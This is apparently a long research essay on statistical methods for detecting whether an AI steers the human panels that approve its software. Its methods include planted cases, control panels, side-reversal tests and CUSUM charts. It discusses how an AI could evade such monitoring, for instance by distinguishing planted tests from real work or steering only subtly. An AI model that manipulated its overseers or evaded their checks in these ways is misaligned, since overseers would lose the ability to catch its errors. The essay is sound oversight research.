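A panel of evaluators can also do well on planted cases because its members know the answers, which makes the oversight procedure look more effective than it is. Suppose evaluators know the answer to 40% of two-option questions and guess on the rest, so they are right 70% of the time. The AI is also right 70% of the time, whether or not the evaluators know the answer. If they trust themselves when they know and copy the AI when they don't, their accuracy is 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%. This is higher than the accuracy of the evaluators or the AI alone, although the evaluators have not caught any AI errors on questions they could not already answer. If all the AI's errors fell on questions the evaluators can't answer, their accuracy would be only 70%.

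Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that something like this happened in an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to an AI outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. They reanalysed the conversations and found that, in a factual quiz, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the AI. Accuracy was highest when people had exchanged no messages. If careful questioning had exposed the AI's mistakes, we might expect longer conversations to have helped. The pattern is only a correlation, since hard questions also produce long conversations, but it is consistent with people answering from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferring to the AI.

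In their own main experiment, 106 freelancers worked on 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a question and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Final accuracy averaged 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so on average participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer unchecked. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The experiment did not involve panels or deliberate manipulation.

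On planted cases, the monitor should compare the panel with a simple rule that accepts whatever the AI recommends. It should also report results separately for cases that members got wrong, or were unsure about, in their sealed first verdicts. If the panel catches the AI's errors only where members were already confident of the right answer, it offers little protection on the work where it most needs the AI's explanations.

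### Later outcomes

Recording which accepted programs later fail takes little effort and requires no artificial cases, but failures may be rare. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a maternity service in which 27 newborns had low scores on a standard health check in one year, ten more than its usual rate of 0.44% would predict. Those figures imply nearly 3,900 births. A panel that judges 100 programs a month would need more than three years to judge that many.

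The monitor also sees outcomes only for software that the panel accepts. If an AI persuades a panel to reject a competitor's sound program, the monitor will have no outcome that shows the mistake. It can partly correct this by running a random sample of rejected programs in a closed test environment. It also has to adjust for how much people use each program, because they find more faults in software that is heavily used.

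### Reversing the side that the AI argues

The monitor can toss a coin for each planted case and instruct the AI to argue for "accept" or "reject" accordingly. Because the toss does not depend on the facts of the case, any systematic difference in verdicts between the two groups must come from the side the AI argued. Two invented panels show the calculation. The middle columns give the share of programs accepted.

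| | Safe, AI argues "accept" | Safe, AI argues "reject" | Dangerous, AI argues "accept" | Dangerous, AI argues "reject" | Effect of the side | Effect of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel that follows the truth | 90% | 80% | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 70 points |
| Panel that follows the AI | 85% | 35% | 65% | 15% | 50 points | 20 points |

The effect of the side is the average difference in verdicts between arguing "accept" and arguing "reject", and the effect of the truth is the average difference in verdicts between safe and dangerous programs.

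Experiments with individuals have found that the side an adviser argues has a large effect on what people believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model randomly told to argue for or against it. Fact-checks classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. In the first study, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, the correlation between people's final judgments and the truth was 0.20 after they talked to an adviser arguing a randomly assigned side, compared with 0.41 after a debate between two sides.

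However, the AI may not follow the instruction it is randomly assigned. In a later study by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was told to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. A monitor who never read the conversations might have concluded that false arguments don't persuade people.

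An AI told which side to argue may argue differently from one pursuing its own aim. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 87% of the time when an AI adviser had to defend the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because it lied badly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four models argue about moral dilemmas and contested opinions before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when their side matched the view they had expressed beforehand, whether they had chosen the side or the researchers had assigned it. In direct comparisons, though, another AI judge rated their arguments against their own views as clearer and more relevant. Side reversal could therefore underestimate the influence of an AI that argues for something it is already inclined to favour.

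The coin also determines when the AI pushes and in which direction, whereas a steering AI would choose both itself. Side reversal therefore measures how far a panel would follow a one-sided AI, but can't show that the AI is one-sided in its ordinary work. The monitor should use it only in exercises that don't affect any approval, and correct any false claims afterwards. Such corrections worked for Costello and colleagues, whose participants ended up believing the theories less than they had at the start.

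Their results also show a weakness in giving an unexposed panel the AI's checked facts. When the model was told to use only accurate claims, its arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 4.6 points, apparently because it selected true facts that suggested a false conclusion. An unexposed panel given the same facts may make the same mistake, so whoever checks them should also look for relevant facts that the AI left out.

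### One design for the five-member panel

Suppose the five evaluators judge 100 programs a month. Ninety are real and ten are planted, of which five are safe and five dangerous. The monitor could combine the components as follows:

1. Each member reviews the software alone and seals a verdict, a level of confidence and a reason.
2. Members read the AI's summary, question the AI and seal a second verdict. On ten real programs, picked at random, they reread the software instead.
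3. Members see one another's verdicts and reasons, discuss them and give their final verdicts.
4. An unexposed panel of five also judges ten real programs, picked at random.
5. The monitor tracks faults in accepted programs for at least a year.
6. Every three months, the panel judges 20 extra planted programs in an exercise with side reversal.

The planted programs take 50 reviews a month, the unexposed panel another 50 and the exercises about 33. Monitoring uses about 133 of 583 reviews, or 23%, not counting the extra time for second verdicts. The sequence of verdicts separates the AI's direct influence from colleagues' influence, but measuring how much discussion amplifies the AI's influence still requires the four-condition experiment. The written reasons help the monitor find mistakes that several members share.

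The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results.

| Planted programs | Exposed panel compared with the unexposed panel | Side-reversal exercise | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts more safe and fewer dangerous ones after AI contact | Differs in both directions, mostly where the AI's facts check out | Follows the truth | Learning |
| Accepts more of both, and tells them apart no better | Accepts more | Follows the side | Steering, or an honest AI that overrates its work |
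| Accepts more of both, but tells them apart better | Accepts more, and checked facts explain part of the gap | Follows both | Learning and steering together |
| No change | Accepts more | Follows the truth | Good evidence on real programs, or steering only on real programs |
| Members converge only after discussion, with no gain in accuracy | The unexposed panel also converges after discussion | Side has little effect | Conformity |
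| Accepts more dangerous ones even in sealed first verdicts | The unexposed panel has not changed | Either | Habits carried over from earlier contact with the AI |

If verdicts on planted programs do not change but the exposed panel accepts more real programs, the monitor has to rely on later outcomes and on checking the AI's claims, because its other comparisons cannot distinguish manipulation from learning.

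A monitor that tracks only total accuracy can easily miss mixed cases. Suppose that, over ten months, the panel judges 50 safe and 50 dangerous planted programs. In the sealed first verdicts, a majority of the panel accepts 35 safe programs and 10 dangerous ones, so 75 decisions are correct. In the final verdicts, the panel accepts 48 safe programs and 16 dangerous ones, so 82 are correct. Accuracy has improved, but the panel now accepts six more dangerous programs.

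Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates the two changes. It converts each acceptance rate into a *z* value, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. Discrimination, the ability to tell safe from dangerous, is the difference between the two *z* values, and leniency is their average.

| | z for safe programs | z for dangerous programs | Discrimination | Leniency |
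|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 0.52 | −0.84 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Final verdicts | 1.75 | −0.47 | 2.22 | 0.64 |

The members seem to have learned something, since discrimination rose, but the AI or the discussion has also made them more willing to accept. With 50 programs of each kind, the rise in leniency is far larger than chance would explain, while the rise in discrimination is borderline. The second sealed verdicts would show whether leniency rose after contact with the AI or only after discussion. Greater leniency may be a correction if the panel was too strict before. An AI that misled members about a few chosen programs could also lower discrimination, so discrimination and leniency do not correspond exactly to learning and steering.

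### Watching the record over time

The monitor will check the results repeatedly, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested ways to detect changes in an AI judge that scores another AI's work. The judge regularly rescored items from a fixed set with human scores, so any shift in those items' scores had to come from the judge. When nothing had changed, an ordinary test repeated after every new score still raised a false alarm in 75% of runs, compared with 3% for a test designed for continuous checking. A monitor can also plant cases among those a human panel reviews, but people remember cases, so it needs new ones of similar difficulty. A shift in the panel's verdicts on them would show that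 the panel had changed, but not whether the cause was manipulation or learning.

Hospitals often use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart to monitor results over time. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the rule for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the panel normally accepts 10% of dangerous planted programs and the monitor wants to detect a rise to 30%. Each wrongful acceptance adds ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, to a running score. Each correct rejection adds ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25, but the score never falls below zero. After multiplying these values by four and rounding, the monitor can add 4 for a wrongful acceptance, subtract 1 for a correct rejection, and raise an alarm at 12.

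| Dangerous planted program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's decision | reject | accept | reject | reject | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| Score | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 13 (alarm) |

If decisions on different programs are independent, this chart raises a false alarm about once every 350 dangerous planted programs and detects the rise to 30% after an average of 19. At five such programs a month, that is one false alarm in nearly six years and detection in about four months. The panel would judge about 340 real programs in those four months. A faster warning would require planting more programs or accepting more false alarms.

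A CUSUM chart always raises a false alarm eventually, but a test based on an *e-process* can limit the chance of ever raising one. The monitor bets against the assumption that nothing has changed, starting with a stake of 1. It triples the stake after each wrongful acceptance and multiplies it by 7/9 after each correct rejection. If the panel still accepts 10% of dangerous programs, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the general rule: if the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α (20 for a 5% risk), the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however often it checks.

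This guarantee makes detection slower if steering begins late. If steering begins at once, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 20 dangerous planted programs. If it begins only after 100 such programs, the stake has by then shrunk to about a hundred-thousandth, and detection takes about 95 more. Li's version reduces this problem by setting each bet according to earlier results, so it bets little while nothing seems to be changing. A CUSUM chart avoids the problem because its score can't fall below zero. For a panel that works for years, the chart is probably the better choice.

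Neither method helps if its assumptions about normal behaviour are wrong. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors built for continuous checking raised alarms in all 135 runs on real streams of forecasting data, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends counting alarms on clean data before relying on a test, which an oversight panel could do by running the chart on the unexposed panel's verdicts for several months.

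### What an alarm should trigger

Suppose an AI steers 1% of panels, and a test flags 80% of steered panels and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 panels, the test flags 80 of the 100 steered ones and 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 14% of the 575 flagged panels were steered.

*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* suggests that a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for most hospital monitoring. That rate works well for common problems. If care were getting worse at 20% of hospitals, 80% of alarms would be correct. For a problem that affects 1% of panels, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.8% for half the alarms to be correct.

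Nobody knows how many panels AI systems steer, and the risk may not be spread evenly. An AI that serves 100 panels should set off the alarm on about 80 if it steers all of them and on about five if it steers none. Counting alarms across panels would clearly distinguish these two cases, but it would not reveal an AI that steers only one or two panels.

Repeating the test on new planted cases also helps. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, two alarms in a row are right about 72% of the time. They are weaker evidence if the same innocent cause could explain both, such as a new kind of software that the panel finds difficult.

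The response should therefore begin with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* recommends checking the data first, because a signal shows that a rate has changed but not why. For a panel, this means checking the answer key for errors and the planted cases for any increase in difficulty. The members should not face a public accusation. In the hospital system described in *Lack of Benefit of Adjusting Adaptively Daily Invitations*, an unusual run of very low staff ratings triggers a confidential notice to senior managers, who investigate, and the running score resets to zero.

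Meanwhile, the monitor can postpone approvals that would be hard to reverse and send the next 20 programs to the unexposed panel, which takes 100 reviews. It can also repeat the test on new planted cases. If the second test also raises an alarm, the monitor should read the AI's conversations with members, stop the AI from contacting them privately, and have the unexposed panel review the programs that members accepted after changing their first verdict.

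## How could the monitoring fail?

If steering and learning produce nearly the same verdicts, no analysis of the verdicts can reliably tell them apart. Imagine all the records that a panel could produce in a year. A test is a rule that marks some of these records as suspicious. Its false-alarm rate, *a*, is the chance that a panel that is only learning produces a suspicious record. The total variation distance, *d*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that steering and learning give to any set of records. The set that the test marks can't differ by more than that, so

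chance of detecting steering ≤ a + d

Suppose that a panel would accept 60% of programs if it were learning and 65% if the AI were steering it, and that decisions on different programs are independent. The table uses a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Programs judged | d | Limit on detection (a + d) | Detection by the best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 45% | 26% |
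| 1,000 | 0.90 | 95% | 95% |

More cases help only if steering and learning affect the verdicts differently. If the panel would accept 60% of programs under either one, *d* is still zero after a million programs, and even the best test catches steering no more often than it raises false alarms.

The limit applies to any test that uses only the verdict record, but the monitor can add information to that record. Suppose half the programs are dangerous. A learning panel accepts 90% of the safe programs and 30% of the dangerous ones, while a steered panel accepts 70% and 50%. Both panels accept 60% overall, so the monitor cannot distinguish them by their decisions alone. If the monitor also knows whether each of 100 programs is safe or dangerous, *d* rises above 0.9.

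In practice, nobody knows *d*, because nobody knows exactly which verdicts steering or learning would produce. An AI that understood the monitoring might also steer in ways that keep *d* small.

### Opponents who know the test

Economists have studied how cartels can evade statistical tests for collusion. Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, distinguishes tests by what it costs a cartel to pass them. Bajari and Ye's test of residual correlation costs nothing to pass, because a cartel can choose losing bids that look independent. Other tests are expensive to pass. Honest bids should rise with distance, but firms in one cartel bid high nearby, where they colluded, and low further away, where they faced competition. To hide this, they would have had to bid lower nearby, or bid higher further away and risk losing contracts there. Harrington expects a clever cartel to weaken such a test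 without defeating it. He also notes that real cartels have failed even the tests that cost nothing to pass.

Japanese construction auctions offer some evidence that cartels do adapt. In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) studied about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national ones, in which the lowest bid wins. In the city auctions, half of the losing bids exceeded the winning bid by no more than 2% of the reserve price (the most the buyer will pay), yet hardly any were extremely close to the winning bid. The researchers call this gap "missing bids".

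The gap is suspicious because winners could have charged more. Suppose a firm wins 100 contracts at $1 million each, and no rival comes within 0.1% of its bids. By bidding slightly less than 0.1% more, it would have won the same contracts and earned almost $100,000 extra. A competing firm would try to take that money, whatever it knew about its rivals. In general, a competing firm that raises its bids by 1% should expect to lose at least about 1% of its wins, since otherwise the increase would be profitable.

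Chassang and colleagues acknowledge that failing this test does not prove collusion, but other evidence supports a connection between the two. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data. In three of them, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. The firms in the fourth initially denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for a while.

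An earlier version of the work, *Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2019), suggests that regulators may have caused the gap. Nearly identical bids are a well-known sign of collusion, so a cartel that wants to avoid attention keeps its bids apart. Over many auctions, this leaves a gap that regulators can also detect. But a cartel might keep its bids apart for another reason, to keep a small mistake from giving the contract to the wrong member.

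### Could a test make collusion easier?

*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which screening strengthens a cartel. The firms are at first too impatient to sustain one, because each would rather undercut the others today than protect its future profits. A regulator then announces that it will investigate every firm in the industry if the winning price suddenly jumps or falls. Now a firm that undercuts the others starts a price war, the price collapses, and that firm is penalized too. The threat of this penalty deters undercutting, so the firms can sustain a cartel.

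Ortner and colleagues propose using only asymptotically safe tests, which a firm that bids competitively is almost certain to pass once there is enough data, whatever the other firms do. A cartel then can't use the test to threaten a firm that leaves and competes. The test has to judge each firm separately, since a cartel could otherwise punish a defector by making the whole industry fail. The researchers prove that, with enough data, safe tests create essentially no new opportunities for collusion. In one of their examples, such a test makes a cartel unworkable.

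This caution makes collusion harder to detect. Among the 30 firms that bid most often in the national auctions, the simplest missing-bids test could rule out fully competitive bidding for only three. A more elaborate version, which also checked whether firms would have gained by lowering their bids, ruled it out for 25, but it required assumptions about profit margins and what bidders knew. Cartels that survive safe tests also adapt until they nearly always pass, so passing is weak evidence of honesty.

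### Detecting collusion that looks like competition

*Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion* (Schurter, 2023) starts from the worst case, in which colluding firms always bid as if they were competing. Ordinary tests then flag colluders no more often than honest firms ("power equal to size"), so *d*, as defined above, is zero. To detect collusion anyway, Schurter looks for an outside change in competition, such as a new bidder arriving for unrelated reasons.

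In his example, the highest bid wins an auction for timber that firm 1 values at $600,000. Firm 1 is colluding with firm 2, so its only real rival is firm 3, and firm 1 bids $300,000. An economist who assumed that all three firms were competing would infer from the pattern of bids that firm 1 valued the timber at $500,000. When firm 4 joins the auction, firm 1 raises its bid to $400,000, and the same calculation gives $560,000. The timber is worth no more than before, so the inferred value would not have changed if firm 1 had been competing.

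Schurter applied the method to timber auctions in British Columbia. He found evidence of collusion by four of the most active firms, using a procedure designed to limit the chance of wrongly naming even one firm to 5%. He estimated that collusion reduced revenue at a typical auction by 6.6%. The method assumes that the change in competition is unrelated to the timber's value and that each firm values it independently.

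### Which of these ideas work for panels?

The missing-bids test has no close equivalent for a panel. Economists can say what a competitive firm would not do, because a firm that wants profit doesn't pass up an easy chance to make more. No similar rule applies to honest evaluators, who may suddenly agree, follow one colleague or change their minds only towards acceptance. Cartel screening also benefits from the chance that a member will confess in return for leniency, whereas evaluators who don't know that an AI is steering them can't report it.

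Tests that honest people pass are more promising. A rule that flags members for changing their minds isn't such a test, because honest members change their minds when they learn something. Checking the reason for the change would be safer. If C now accepts a program because line 40 blocks malicious input, somebody can check whether line 40 does that. An honest member with a checkable reason should usually pass, whatever the AI or the other members do. But the check would miss an AI that persuades people with true but carefully selected facts, and it could fail an honest member who relies on experience that is hard to put into words.

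Ortner and colleagues point out that a regulator can safely combine a safe test with an unsafe one if it acts only when a firm fails both. Similarly, a monitor could use unusual agreement or timing to decide which verdicts to examine, then clear any member whose reasons are sound.

Planted programs work as a test when the AI can't distinguish them from real ones, because it can then pass only by not promoting dangerous programs. If it can distinguish them, it can behave well on the planted programs and steer the panel on the rest. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so good results on planted programs are weaker evidence about the panel's everyday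 work.

Schurter's approach may be the most useful for panels. The monitor can randomly change something that matters to an AI seeking approval but doesn't affect whether the software is safe. For example, it could require three votes for acceptance in some cases and four in others, and tell the AI but not the evaluators. If evaluators are more likely to accept when the AI needs four votes, the AI's input must depend on the voting rule. An honest AI might also explain its work more thoroughly when it has more people to convince, so the monitor would still need to check whether the additional acceptances were correct.

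### When the unexposed panel uses the AI

Monitoring can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. The unexposed panel, for instance, is useful only if its members avoid the AI, which may be difficult if they use the same system for other work. At ICML, 22.5% of reviewers admitted using an LLM despite the ban. If each member of an unexposed panel of five had the same chance of using the AI privately, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of them did.

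Suppose the AI raises acceptance by 10 percentage points, and private use has the same effect as official use. If 22.5% of the verdicts on the unexposed panel involve private use, the gap between the panels shrinks to 7.75 points, even if members don't influence each other. The monitor then needs roughly 380 programs instead of 230 to detect the gap. If everyone used the AI, the gap would disappear.

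A monitor can correct for private use if its rate is known. Dividing 7.75 by 0.775, the share of verdicts that remain unaffected, gives 10 again. But people who break a rule have a reason to hide it, and a survey that misses half of them would leave the corrected figure too low. It is safer to have the unexposed panel work on computers that can't reach the AI.

### Small panels and changing cases

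A panel of five provides little data about any two members. In 100 cases with known answers, the two evaluators in the earlier copying example would share about eight errors, compared with four if they worked independently. Because there are ten pairs to test, the monitor should flag only pairs that share at least 11 errors, to keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5%. A pair that copies in this way would be flagged only 18% of the time. When a member is replaced, four of the ten pairs also lose their history.

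A change in the mix of cases can also change the agreement rate. Suppose, as before, that A and B are each right on 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. They then agree on about 91% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones. If easy cases rise from half of all cases to four fifths, overall agreement rises from 73% to 83%, although neither evaluator has changed. This could easily happen as the AI improves and more of its software is obviously sound. Conversely, a shift towards harder cases could hide a real increase in agreement.

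The monitor can deal with this by comparing cases of similar difficulty. People who have not seen the AI's input should rate each case's difficulty before anyone on the panel sees that input. Otherwise, an AI that makes a hard case look easy would also lead the monitor to group that case with easy ones.

### New guidelines

A new rule can produce the same pattern in verdicts as a slanted summary. If managers tell evaluators to reject any program that sends passwords without encryption, evaluators who used to disagree about such programs will begin to agree at about the same time.

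The unexposed panel helps here if it receives the rule on the same day, because its verdicts should change too. On both panels, the change should be limited to programs that send passwords. If the rule arrives together with a new version of the AI, the monitor can't tell their effects apart using the exposed panel's record alone. Managers could introduce the rule to different panels in different months, in random order, so that the monitor can compare panels with and without it.

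Comparing the panels is less useful if the AI helped write the rule. The AI then has some influence on an unexposed panel that follows the rule, even though the panel's members have never seen a summary or talked to the AI. Someone who has not worked with the AI should therefore review the rule before the unexposed panel adopts it.

### Evaluators who know that someone is watching

Monitoring may also change how evaluators work. They may read the code more carefully, but they may also try to protect their records. An evaluator who knows that the monitor counts changes of mind could stick to a first verdict that now looks wrong. Another might give every first verdict with low confidence, so that a later change attracts less attention. If the monitor treats high agreement as suspicious, evaluators might even disagree just to avoid suspicion.

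These reactions are easier to handle when monitoring is constant, because they then affect all the panel's work. Occasional exercises are harder to interpret, since members may be more careful during the exercise than in an ordinary week. If monitoring starts on the day the panel first uses the AI, the monitor can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the AI. If it started a few months earlier, the monitor would have a record of how the panel behaves when members know about the monitoring but have no contact with the AI.

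### Suspecting an honest member

The monitor may wrongly flag an overseer who changed their mind for good reasons, or a specialist who persuaded their colleagues. Most alarms are false when manipulation is rare.

Suppose C changes a verdict 20 times a year and is right to do so 16 times. After a manager asks whether the AI has influenced C, C becomes cautious and makes only half as many changes. If the ten missing changes are typical, eight would have corrected a wrong verdict and two would have introduced a mistake, so C ends the year with six more wrong verdicts than before. Colleagues who hear about the questioning may become cautious too, and panel members would then learn less from each other and from the AI.

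Removing C could do more damage. If C was the only member who understood security, the panel may become easier to mislead. An AI that wanted its software approved would then benefit from the false alarm.

The monitor can reduce these risks by asking members for a reason every time they change a verdict, so that being asked does not mark anyone as a suspect. Managers who decide on pay or promotion should not see the alarms. If C's reason proves correct, the monitor should record that next to the verdict so that the change does not count against C in later tests.
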